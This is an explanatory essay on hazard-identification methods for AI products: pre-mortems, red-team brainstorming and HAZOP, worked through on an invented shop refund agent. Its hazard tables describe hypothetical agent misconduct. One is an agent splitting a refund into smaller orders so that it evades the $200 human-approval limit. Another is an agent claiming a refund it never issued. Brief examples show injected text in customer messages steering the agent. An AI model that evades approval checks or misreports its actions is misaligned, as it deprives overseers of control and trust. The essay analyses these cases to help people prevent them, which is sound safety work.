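Developers of the most advanced models are not all optimists. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to them, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely, and some insiders want to stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.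 OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage.

Worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and the article does not give their share of the staff. An engineer can also fear a future model and still overlook a double refund in this week's product. But the article is good evidence against the simple claim that developers cannot see danger in what they build. These employees already believe the danger is serious, and they doubt that their executives will act on it.

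The bias may therefore lie partly in what organisations write down and act on. *Bridging the risk gap*, a Cranfield University study of the risks behind critical events in organisations, found that 98% of the risks were knowable and that 94% of those had been identified. Most of the trouble came from how managers dealt with the identified risks. Hindsight probably inflates the 98% figure, because a risk looks more knowable once it has caused a disaster.

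These figures are hard to reconcile with Hsu and Weir's report that the problems space programmes ran into had often never been on their risk lists. Both could be right if people knew about problems that the official lists left out. Differences between the projects could also explain the conflict. The risk section of a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses and limits, can omit known problems in the same way.

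A company can check its official hazard list for omissions by having an outsider collect a private list from each developer before the official one exists, and later comparing them. If a hazard appears only on the private lists, the organisation lost it. If customers or clerks can name a hazard that appears on none of the lists, the developers misjudged it or did not dare to mention it even in private.

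### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is to change what people think about just before they make the list. Keil and Lee (2019), in *Judgment and Decision Making in Managing IT Project Risks*, gave 68 project managers a description of a software project. Half wrote about how the team was carrying it out and half about why, before listing risks. The "how" group listed an average of 2.50 risks, compared with 1.72 for the "why" group, a statistically significant difference.

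The experiment had no control group, so thinking about "how" may have helped or thinking about "why" may have done harm. Either way, the shop should not open its session with a speech about the agent's benefits. It could ask the developers to describe, step by step, what happens to a refund request. However, Keil and Lee found in a separate experiment that managers who thought in concrete terms were less willing to carry out responses to risks, so a detailed walk-through may produce a better list but less action.

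Developers should also misjudge less if they look at the product as if it were somebody else's. In a 2012 study by Buehler and colleagues, described in a Colby College blog post, people who pictured a task from a third-person viewpoint generally considered more possible setbacks. The shop could ask its developers what might go wrong with an identical agent at a competitor, and then have them explain why each hazard does not apply to their own agent. These studies dealt with setbacks in finishing tasks, so the exercise is promising but untested for hazards.

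Reminding people of past failures is a popular remedy with weaker support. In Jørgensen's Vietnamese experiment, the developers who searched longer spent at least five minutes recalling what had gone wrong in similar work, and had a short checklist. Their median estimate was still a third lower than the other group's. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification*, Emmons et al. (2018) designed a checklist for aerospace projects that targets four cognitive biases, and validated it with a survey of experts. Such a survey can show that experts find the checklist sensible, but not that teams who use it miss fewer risks.

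None of these exercises gives a silent developer a reason to speak. Private or anonymous answers make speaking up less risky, and a reward can add an incentive. One interviewee in the study by Martelaro and colleagues had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred. This is only one anecdote, and the scheme pays nothing for a warning that leads the company to prevent the failure. Paying for each new hazard that an independent reviewer considers serious would avoid this problem.

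### Sorting the list by who is to blame

Anyone who has a finished list can check it for causes that the developers avoided. The first step is to complete each item with "because", since an item such as "the agent insults a customer" blames nobody yet. The next is to sort the items into five groups according to who or what is at fault. This is one way to sort the nine items on the shop's first list:

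| Who or what is to blame | Items |
|---|---|
| Users | None |
| Attackers | Tricked refund, stolen password |
| Suppliers | Payment service failure, changed language model |
| The team's own design | Invented policy, leaked records, wrong amount, double refund, insult |
| The company's own management | None |

The groups for users and management are empty, so the organiser asks for examples for both. A customer might enter someone else's order number by mistake. A manager might set a launch date before the tests are finished, or expect the employee to approve 60 refunds an hour.

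The result depends on how people complete the sentences. The developers could say that the agent insults customers because the supplier trained the model badly, or because nobody on the team tested it with angry customers. If they blamed the supplier for both the insult and the invented policy, the number of items attributed to their own design would fall from five to three. Two people who did not write the list should therefore sort it separately, then discuss the items they disagree on.

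An empty group is a reason to ask again, but it doesn't prove bias. For example, an internal tool that no outsider can reach may have few attackers. A full group can also mislead if it contains only minor hazards, so comparing the ratings across groups is useful too. If the team has rated everything under its own design as minor and everything under suppliers as severe, it may be judging its own work as leniently as Keil's managers perhaps judged theirs. Whoever collects answers for the management group should not report to those managers, or the group may stay empty because people are afraid to fill it.

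## Pre-mortems and red-team brainstorming

In a pre-mortem, the person in charge asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed and explain why. Developers who are afraid to blame their managers or themselves may then speak more freely, because naming a weakness counts as doing the exercise well, but in an ordinary planning meeting it might sound disloyal. Red-team brainstorming also makes criticism part of the job, by having people speak as a fraudster or an angry customer instead of as themselves.

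### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem with colleagues. His *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) briefly describes the steps. *The Pre-Mortem*, a National Weather Service handout based on an earlier book by Klein, adds timings. The whole exercise takes about an hour.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed completely. In the handout, the leader looks into a crystal ball that reveals a disaster but not its cause.
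3. Everyone spends about three minutes writing down reasons for the failure, alone, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves because they are impolitic.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, and then each person in turn reads a different one. They go round until the lists are empty, while somebody records every reason.
5. The project manager uses the list to improve the plan. The handout advises dealing with the two or three greatest concerns at once, holding another meeting about the rest, and rereading the list every three or four months.

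Writing alone before speaking reduces production blocking in any brainstorm. The announcement in step 2 distinguishes the pre-mortem, so an experiment that compares a full pre-mortem with a talking group tests two changes at once, the solo writing and the announcement.

Klein describes a project to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had been silent during a long kickoff meeting said in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut, and the project succeeded. The story fits the idea that people keep quiet about problems they know of, but a single example chosen by the method's inventor is weak evidence of how often the method works.

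### A pre-mortem on the shop's agent

Suppose that the shop invites its five developers, the employee who approves large refunds and a clerk who used to issue them. The leader spends ten minutes on how a refund request moves through the system. Then the leader says that a year has passed, that the agent has done so much harm to the shop and its customers that the shop has switched it off for good, and that everyone should write down why. After removing what was already on the first list, they have five new items:

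- Managers brought the launch forward to catch the Christmas rush, and the team skipped its tests of orders with several items.
- The approval queue grew so long that the employee stopped reading the requests.
- The engineer who wrote the agent's instructions left, and nobody updated them when the returns policy changed.
- The shop raised the agent's limit from $200 to $500 to save staff time, and nobody reviewed the risk.
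- Customers who complained about the agent got their reply from the agent.

The project manager can act on some of these the same day, for instance by naming someone to keep the instructions up to date and by sending complaints to a human. The items are invented to illustrate the kind of answer the question elicits. Most are about the company, whereas the developers' first list had nothing under "the company's own management".

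The shop could repeat the exercise later. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, proposes a "midmortem" halfway through a project, because earlier research found that teams are most open to changing how they work at that point. The evidence for the midmortem itself is feedback from 14 executive MBA students. For an AI product, the day the supplier replaces the underlying model might be a better time than the midpoint.

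### Where the 30% comes from

Articles that recommend pre-mortems often say that pre-mortems make people 30% better at finding reasons. The figure comes from an experiment that predates the pre-mortem, reported in *Back to the Future* by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to Klein, the experiment showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

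Collins's *The premortem* points out that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues, who ran the experiment, counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the extra reasons could have been excellent or worthless. To find out whether people identified reasons correctly, they would have needed to use events whose real causes came to light later and compare those causes with what people had written.

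Later accounts depart further from the experiment. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* credits the 1989 study with a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, as if it had tested forecasting. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* changes the figure to a 30% chance of identifying future outcomes correctly.

Saying "it has failed" instead of "it might fail" places the failure in the past and makes it certain. Mitchell and colleagues varied these separately and concluded that the certainty caused the increase, not the timing. A leader who softens the announcement to "let's suppose this could have gone badly" may therefore lose most of the benefit, even with the past tense.

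A study of lawyers fits this explanation. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), researchers asked lawyers to set a goal for a case and say how confident they were of reaching it, then compared their answers with the results. Overall, the lawyers were overconfident. Some had first listed reasons why they *might* not reach the goal, but their confidence matched the results no better than the others' did. However, none of them had to explain a failure as if it were certain, so the study can't show that certainty would have helped.

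### Effects on confidence

The best-supported effect of a pre-mortem is to make people less confident in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Different groups did a pre-mortem, wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, or listed only cons, and a control group did none of these. Both kinds of list lowered confidence more than the control condition did, and the pre-mortem lowered it the most. Collins puts the pre-mortem's effect at about twice that of either list.

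Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found the effect again with a different plan, in which a university gave everyone five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Among 53 students, those who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. The effect was large (0.81 standard deviations), but with so few students the true size could be quite different. Veinott worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication.

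In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did one in groups. They took this as a sign that group discussion did no harm, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. They also wrote that pre-mortems led to better ideas, although the results they reported were ratings of confidence and understanding.

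These findings seem to conflict with Jørgensen's, in which software developers who searched for more risks became more optimistic. The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. Jørgensen's developers listed things that could go wrong and then forecast success, while people in a pre-mortem first had to assume that the project had failed. Jørgensen also chose simple systems, which may have affected the result. No experiment has given both instructions to the same developers for the same project.

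Lowering a team's confidence is useful only if the team was overconfident. Nobody knew how the flu plan would have fared, so Veinott and colleagues could show that confidence fell but not that it became more accurate. Confidence also recovered when their participants went on to write solutions, and it rose most in the pre-mortem group. The shop's team might likewise leave the room reassured by five remedies on a whiteboard that nobody has carried out.

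### Effects on the list itself

For hazard identification, the quality of the reasons matters more than confidence, but fewer experiments have measured it. The most relevant experiment is in Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, and a related journal article. It compared pre-mortems with brainstorming among 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry, working in teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the two methods, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse.

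A panel of senior faculty scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 on both. According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams found significantly more good risks and made better changes to the plan. They also more often found the "black swans", unlikely and very costly problems that had arisen unexpectedly in the real project on which Gallop based the scenario.

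This is good evidence by the standards of the field. Both groups of teams had the same amount of time. The judges were blind to the method and could compare the lists with real black swans. But the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, and members of a team influence each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 101. If the pre-mortem teams followed Klein's steps, they wrote in silence while the brainstorming teams talked, and some or all of their advantage could have come from the silent writing. A fairer comparison would be with teams that write in silence about what *might* go wrong.

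Auditors provide a second comparison. Dickinson reports that Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the type of audit team discussions on auditors' generation*, tested how well 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms identified possible frauds, and that the pre-mortem produced more risks and better ones than brainstorming did. Fraud in a client's accounts is closer than a torpedo to the problem of eliciting hazards from AI developers, since somebody is trying to hide it. However, the auditors were examining other people's companies, so they had less reason to protect the work than developers do.

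*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, with 68 members in all, that held a pre-mortem early in a year-long project to build a computer game. On average, each team found 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Most of the reasons concerned carrying out the design, communication within the team and the complexity of the game, such as too many levels. Yet few teams then made their game simpler. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another method would have found fewer reasons. It does show that developers can identify a fault in their own plan, propose a remedy and still leave the plan unchanged.

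### Blaming causes outside one's control

A pre-mortem could also produce a long list of excuses for the people who wrote it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) tested this in three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set a health goal or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined success, which the researchers called a "preparade", or imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. Some studies also had a control group that did none of these exercises.

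The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with the preparade. But people who explained an imagined failure were more likely to give causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely than the others to take steps to improve their results, such as researching the question or revising a prediction.

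Gandhi and colleagues call this self-serving, and the pattern fits, but some of these explanations may be true. A wrong prediction about a basketball game is often bad luck, and a person who predicts well may deserve some credit. The participants also worked alone, online, on tasks that most of them would not have to defend to colleagues. The game developers mostly blamed causes within their own control, which suggests that the bias is weaker, or easier to overcome, when a team discusses a product it is building. But the game developers had no comparison group, so the two results are hard to weigh against each other.

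Developers of the shop's agent could follow Klein's instructions without mentioning their own work. They might write that the supplier changed the model, that organised criminals targeted the shop and that the courts changed consumer law. All three are possible and should stay on the list. After the first round, the leader could announce a second failure and add that the team could have prevented it with the time and money it had. Nobody has tested this version, but it takes only another three minutes of writing, and sorting the list by who is to blame would show whether it worked.

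Some leaders have political reasons to avoid pre-mortems. In an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend them for national security strategies but warn that the results may leak and that opponents may use the exercise to weaken a plan. They have therefore run pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. But a hazard list has to be written down so that people can analyse the hazards and check later whether anyone dealt with them. An AI company that fears a leak could record the hazards without the names of the people who raised them.

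### Playing the adversary or the critic

Red-team brainstorming starts from a person instead of a failure. The organiser chooses roles by asking who could gain from misusing the system and who could suffer even without misuse. Each role needs a goal and resources, because "think like an attacker" is almost as open-ended as "What could go wrong?" A fraudster with one account and an afternoon suggests different hazards from a group with a thousand accounts and six months.

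| Role | Goal | Resources | Item for the shop's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised fraudsters | Money | Many accounts and plenty of time | Many small false claims, none of which reaches the employee |
| Someone looking for a former partner | A home address | The customer's name and date of birth | The agent gives personal details to a person who sounds like the customer |
| Dishonest employee | A share of the refunds | Permission to approve large refunds | The employee approves false claims from a friend |
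| Customer who is owed money | A refund | An order number and ten minutes | The agent misunderstands the request, and the customer gives up |
| Consumer journalist | A story about unfairness | Fifty test purchases | The agent treats customers worse if they write poor English |

The first three roles are adversaries, so they elicit examples of misuse. The customer and the journalist are critics who raise failures that involve no hostile act, such as the wrongly refused refund that the developers left off their first list. A team that plays only adversaries will miss these failures.

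Each participant can take one role, write a list for ten minutes, then swap lists with a neighbour and add to theirs. The organiser then rewrites each item as a hazard and the general way it could happen. For example, "Fraudsters obtain refunds by staying below the approval limit" is specific enough for the shop to design a check. The list does not need working instructions for the fraud, and including them would be dangerous if the document leaked.

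AI companies usually use "red-teaming" to mean attacking a running model. Such a test can confirm that a certain kind of message tricks the agent into paying a refund, while a brainstorm can only suggest that it might. But a brainstorm can happen before there is anything to test, when the design is still easy to change. It can also cover hazards such as a dishonest employee, which sending messages to the model won't reveal. The shop can then use the list from the brainstorm to decide what to test.

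### Assigned critics and sincere ones

People who play a role may argue less persuasively than people who believe what they say. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was told to argue against the majority as devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the three versions of the assigned role.

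An assigned critic may still be better than no critic, though worse than someone who really disagrees. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's advice that nobody had criticised.

Both papers are about groups that discuss a problem or make a decision, which is a different task from listing hazards. A developer who silently lists hazards while playing a fraudster doesn't have to convince anyone, so insincerity may do little harm at that stage. It could do more harm when the team decides which items to take seriously, since colleagues can dismiss an objection that its author never claimed to believe. If an engineer thinks the launch is too early, the organiser should let that engineer make the case rather than assign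 it to someone who doesn't believe it.

### Outsiders and insiders

A company also has to decide whether to use outside critics. According to the weather service's handout, Klein thinks pre-mortems are more effective than red teams, partly because red teams are made up of outsiders, who are expensive and so seldom meet more than once. The handout gives no data for this, and Klein has an obvious interest in favoring pre-mortems.

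The two methods also work together. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an external red team that reviewed strategies and concepts for the US Department of Defense. The team used pre-mortems in a couple of dozen reviews, and Miller recalls that it learned something new every time. There is no count of what the same team would have found by other means.

Outsiders have no product to defend, which was de Jong's reason for excluding developers from brainstorming sessions. Dickinson describes a 2014 study in which Faily, Parkin and Lyle used pre-mortems to look for cybersecurity risks and found that people without a background in information technology could readily contribute. But an outsider who plays the fraudster may not know that the agent reads an order's status from a copy of the database that is an hour out of date. A developer would know, and could explain how a second refund might get through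 before the first one appears. One sensible arrangement is for outsiders to play the roles while a developer answers their factual questions, without arguing about whether an attack would work.

### Criticism of AI red-teaming

Readers can't tell much about what a company did from the term "red-teaming" alone. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed published research and real exercises and found that red-teaming varied in its purpose, what the testers examined, the setting and what happened as a result. They also criticised the lack of agreed standards for reporting the work. In their view, presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety with little substance.

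Companies can fairly object to disclosure because publishing successful attacks can help criminals repeat them. They can also argue that a medical chatbot and a refund agent need different tests, so one fixed definition of red-teaming would suit neither. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. Outsiders still cannot tell a thorough private exercise from a superficial one.

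Companies can resolve much of this disagreement by publishing the conditions of the exercise and keeping the attacks secret. For a brainstorm, the shop could state which roles people played, what goals and resources each role had, who took part and how many hours they spent. That information wouldn't help anyone commit fraud, but a reader would notice if every role was a thief and nobody represented the customers.

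### What each method tends to find

Klein's other examples of reasons from pre-mortems include interest in a billion-dollar project fading after the chief executive retired, and a business-case deadline that nobody had mentioned in a 90-minute meeting. Like the game developers' reasons, these are about how an organisation runs a project. People asked to explain a failed project naturally think of budgets, deadlines and colleagues, while people asked to play a fraudster think of ways to steal. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same AI product, so the evidence for this difference comes from what the questions ask and from published examples.

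A pre-mortem can miss safety problems because a project can succeed while it harms people. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses one refund in 20 and most of those customers give up. The shop saves money and nobody would call the project a failure, so a team explaining why "the project failed" has little reason to mention the refusals. Someone playing the role of a customer who is owed money would think of them right away. The leader of a pre-mortem can also bring them up by announcing a harm instead of a business failure, for example that hundreds of customers lost money they were owed and the shop took a year to notice.

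Red-team brainstorming has the opposite gap. A fraudster doesn't care that the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions has left, and may never learn of it, so participants playing fraudsters are unlikely to raise it. Adding more criminal roles might produce many more ways to steal a refund, but it would not put the engineer's departure on the list. Both methods also depend on which failures and roles the organiser chooses, and neither takes the team through a refund step by step.

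## HAZOP: asking about deviations with guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) takes a team through a refund step by step. For each part of the design, the team writes down what the part should do, then uses guide words to ask how it could deviate from that.

### Origin and procedure

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, developed HAZOP in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guidance page from the British Ministry of Defence, ICI had reviewed how it checked new plant designs and decided the results depended too heavily on who was in the team. Other chemical companies took up HAZOP after the Flixborough disaster of 1974, which killed 28 people, and the oil, food and water industries followed. An international standard, IEC 61882, now describes it for many kinds of system.

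The ministry's example is a tanker that pumps fuel to another ship at sea. One line of the study goes like this:

1. The leader picks a part of the design, here the hose, pump and valves between the two vessels.
2. The team states the intention, which is to move fuel from the tanker to the ship's tank.
3. The team combines a guide word with a property of the part to get a deviation. "Reverse" and "flow" give fuel running backwards.
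4. The team looks for causes and consequences. When somebody disconnects the hose, fuel may siphon back, spill and catch fire.
5. The team notes the existing safeguard, which is that the operator closes a valve first.
6. If the safeguard looks too weak, the team recommends an action, here a valve that lets fuel through in only one direction.

The team then takes the next guide word, and after the last one it moves to the next part. The first seven words below are the usual core, and the standard adds the last four for time and order.

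| Guide word | Meaning | Example for the fuel transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing that the designers intended happens | No fuel flows |
| More | Too much of a quantity | Fuel flows too fast |
| Less | Too little of a quantity | Fuel flows too slowly |
| As well as | The intended thing happens, and something else too | Water arrives with the fuel |
| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | The fuel arrives without its additive |
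| Reverse | The opposite happens | Fuel runs back |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | The wrong liquid arrives |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The pump starts ahead of schedule |
| Late | Too late by the clock | The pump stops after the tank is full |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | The pump starts before the crew connects the hose |
| After | Too late in the sequence | The crew opens the valve after starting the pump |

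Some combinations of guide word and parameter need interpretation, and others, such as "no temperature", are meaningless. Primatech, an American process-safety company, points out that "as well as flow" means little until somebody asks what else could happen while the liquid flows, such as a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe. Primatech also warns that beginners confuse deviations with their causes and consequences. At the shop, the deviation "more refund" means that the agent refunds too much. "The model misread the order" is a cause, and "the shop loses money" is a consequence.

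### The team and its leader

According to Primatech, a team usually has three to eight members, most of whom should design, run or maintain the system. The leader prepares the list of parts, puts each deviation to the team, keeps the discussion moving and makes sure the record is complete. Rausand (2005) says the leader should have no responsibility for the process under study. A scribe often keeps the record. Primatech suggests adding a devil's advocate and a senior engineer who has never worked on the process and can question what everyone else takes for granted.

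HAZOP needs developers because they know what each part should do, although De Jong wanted them excluded from brainstorms. The independent leader and the outside engineer therefore have to make up for the developers' bias. The shop might choose a leader from another department, the engineer who handles payments, the engineer who writes the agent's instructions, the employee who approves large refunds, a former refund clerk and a scribe.

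Primatech estimates that a HAZOP takes two hours for a small, simple part of a chemical plant and four to six hours or more for a complex one. If each of the four parts of the shop's system takes two hours, six people will spend 48 person-hours. A short e-mail survey of five developers would take less than two person-hours.

### The shop's agent, cell by cell

Software has no pipes, so the team can use flows of information as its parts. Four of them have these intentions:

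- **Customer message:** the customer's request reaches the agent complete and in time, and the agent treats it as a request, not as an instruction from the shop.
- **Record lookup:** before deciding, the agent reads the current record of the customer who is writing, and nobody else's.
- **Refund order:** the agent orders one payment of the sum owed to the customer who paid, after the goods come back.
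- **Approval request:** for a refund above $200, the agent sends the employee an accurate summary and waits for an answer.

Four flows and 11 guide words make 44 cells. If the team considered the content, recipient and timing of each flow separately, there would be 132. The table shows eight filled cells and two useless ones. The last column compares them with the nine items the developers listed in answer to an open question.

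| Flow and guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Would an open question find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message, as well as | The message also contains text that looks like an order from the shop | A fraudster put it there | The agent pays a refund that the shop does not owe | Yes, it did |
| Customer message, late | The agent reads the message after the return period has ended | A backlog after a holiday | The agent refuses a claim that the customer made in time | Probably not |
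| Customer message, less | No clear meaning | | | Empty cell |
| Record lookup, no | The agent decides without opening the record | The customer has already quoted the order details | The agent refunds an order that never existed | Probably not |
| Record lookup, other than | The agent opens another customer's record | Two customers share a name | A stranger sees the customer's address | Yes, it did |
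| Refund order, no | The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way but orders no payment | The agent writes its reply and skips the payment step | The customer waits for nothing | Probably not |
| Refund order, part of | Each order covers only part of the sum | The limit blocks $390, so the agent tries two orders of $195 | The employee never sees the refund | Probably not |
| Refund order, reverse | The agent charges the customer | The payment software can take money as well as return it | The customer loses money twice | Probably not |
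| Approval request, part of | The summary leaves out an earlier refund | The agent shortens a long history | The employee approves a second refund | Probably not by this route |
| Approval request, reverse | The employee asks the agent for permission | | | Absurd cell |

For the split refund, the team would record the $200 limit as the existing safeguard. It would then notice that the limit applies to each order, not to the total, and might recommend a limit on what one customer can receive in 30 days. A leader who saves time by skipping cells that sound absurd would miss the reversed refund, even though the payments engineer can say within a minute whether the agent's software can charge a card.

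One way of filling all 44 cells gives 11 deviations that lead back to the developers' list, 21 that don't, nine that repeat another cell and three that make no sense. These figures only illustrate the method, because the example is invented and several of the 21 are minor.

The grid also misses four of the developers' nine items: the invented returns policy, the insult, the stolen password and the supplier's change to the model. The first two concern the agent's reply to the customer, and the stolen password concerns the employee's decision. Neither is among the four flows, so no cell covers them. The changed model could be a cause in almost any cell, but the team would have to think of it without a guide word.

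### Adapting the words to software and machine learning

Engineers who apply HAZOP to software often replace the single guide words with phrases. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, describes a version by Lawrence that has separate phrases for each software quality, such as accuracy, capacity and security. One phrase is "function executes when trigger conditions are not satisfied". For the shop, this could mean the agent pays a refund when the customer only asked how refunds work.

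A Korean project used such phrases to check the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The team asked 20 questions about each of 19 modules, 380 in all. When the team asked what would happen if a sensor reading fell below its possible range, it found that the module handled the bad value properly, but only after finishing all its other calculations. Like much of a HAZOP's output, this finding was useful but not alarming. The delay did not affect safety, but the team suggested checking the value first.

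With machine learning, many faults arise while developers train a model, before anyone uses it. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, therefore apply HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the model's internal structure. They tried this on an underwater vehicle that finds and enters a dock by itself. At the system level, "no action" meant that the vehicle drifted on the current because its camera sent no data. At the development level, "wrong label" meant that people had mislabelled training images, which made the model less accurate.

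Qi and colleagues also add five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data) and "incapable" (nobody can label part of the data). Primatech would presumably call them unnecessary, since it holds that the standard words can generate any conceivable deviation. Primatech may be right logically, because data altered by an attacker is "other than" the intended data, but a team may not think of attackers without a guide word to remind them. Qi and colleagues did not test whether their words help teams find more hazards, and they admit that the choice of guide words is quite subjective.

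The shop can use the top level, but the other two are less useful to it because the supplier trained the model and the shop cannot inspect the training data. It could still ask about the parts of development it controls, such as the agent's instructions and the test conversations.

Worked HAZOPs of language-model agents seem to be rare. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP among the strategies that could make systems built on language models safer. Other recent work describes agent failures that fit the guide words well, although it did not use the words to find them. *AgentDoG* (2026) lists agents that omit steps ("part of"), carry them out in the wrong order ("before" and "after") or fail to act when they should ("no"). In the tests described in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent fails if it does its task but also changes something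 in an app that the task did not call for ("as well as"). It also fails if it claims an action it never took, such as issuing a refund. Neither paper tests whether a team using the guide words would think of these failures before seeing them.

### SWIFT and FMEA

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) keeps the team, the leader and the written record but drops the search through every cell. For each of the leader's prompts, the team asks "what if" questions about the whole system or a few large pieces of it. At the shop, the prompt "wrong person" might lead someone to ask what happens if a thief writes from a customer's e-mail account. The team could finish in an afternoon, which makes SWIFT a sensible choice while the design still changes every week. But SWIFT doesn't require the team to consider the approval request, so they can overlook a dull part of the system as easily as they could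 in a brainstorm.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from components instead of intentions. For each way a component could fail, the team records the causes, the effects and what to do about them. The shop's order database, for example, could stop responding, return old data or return the wrong customer's data. Teikari notes that engineers know from experience and manufacturers' data how hardware fails, but generally don't know the failure modes of software components. A language model's failure modes are even harder to list, since "gives a wrong answer" covers almost everything it could do badly. An FMEA table also has no obvious row for the split refund, because no component fails.

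### Where HAZOP fits AI badly

HAZOP assumes that problems come from deviations from what a system is intended to do, but the intention behind a general-purpose model may not be specific enough. If developers intend it to help people with whatever they ask, almost nothing counts as "other than" what they intended. *ARGOS* (2026) makes this objection about robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Existing methods start from a fixed list of functions, such as "lift" or "navigate", but people's instructions create new behaviour that isn't on the list.

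The usual reply is to study the deployed system instead of the model. The shop's agent uses a general-purpose model, but the shop knows exactly what a refund order should do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) similarly derives an agent's risks from the elements of the system around it. This approach works for the shop, and the company that built the model can apply it to its own procedures, such as the rules on who may start a training run or give a model internet access. But the company cannot write an intention for every use its customers will find.

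HAZOP looks for deviations from a stated intention, so it can miss hazards that arise when the agent does what was intended. If the shop's returns policy is unfair and the agent applies it perfectly, there is no deviation to find. Nor is there one when an employee stops reading requests because the agent is nearly always right. De Jong's objection to searches that start from a system's functions therefore applies to HAZOP too, though less strongly, because a guide word such as "more" could prompt people to consider whether there are too many requests.

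A study also depends on its diagram, as the missing reply and the missing decision show. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) reports that the first edition of the standard only noted that HAZOP does not consider activities missing from the design drawings. The second edition suggests partial remedies, including extra prompts such as "access" and "maintenance" and a final common-sense check against a checklist. At the shop, the former clerk could help with less effort by checking the diagram before the meeting.

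HAZOP also takes one deviation at a time, which the ministry's guidance lists as a drawback. Like NOPSEMA, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that going through a complex system part by part is not enough, because the parts interact. The shop's 44 cells would make 946 pairs, too many to discuss, but the team can instead follow each consequence into the next flow. For example, a late refund leads an impatient customer to send a second message, and if the agent's copy of the record is out of date, the agent issues a second refund. The standard warns that the team may not follow every path in a highly interlinked system.

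HAZOP work is repetitive, and tired people may search less well. MacGregor's *Results Matter* compares a real HAZOP at an oil facility with a rival method that MacGregor promotes. In the first two sections of the facility, the HAZOP team listed 38 different causes of trouble, and the rival method produced 37. In the last two sections, the HAZOP team listed 20, and the rival method produced 56. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or short of time. At a second facility, however, the HAZOP did relatively better in the later sections, so fatigue is only one possible explanation.

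Leaders can make a HAZOP less tedious by choosing the meaningful combinations in advance, as the standard now recommends, and by starting with the most dangerous flow. Language models can draft the entries, but *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid.

Timing is also awkward. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) places the study at the final design stage, before construction begins, but AI products rarely have a final design. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) says that hazard analysis takes too much time to fit easily into fast, continuous development, and that developers who may know little about safety engineering often have to do it. The shop could repeat only the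 rows that a change affects, but a new model from the supplier may affect all of them.

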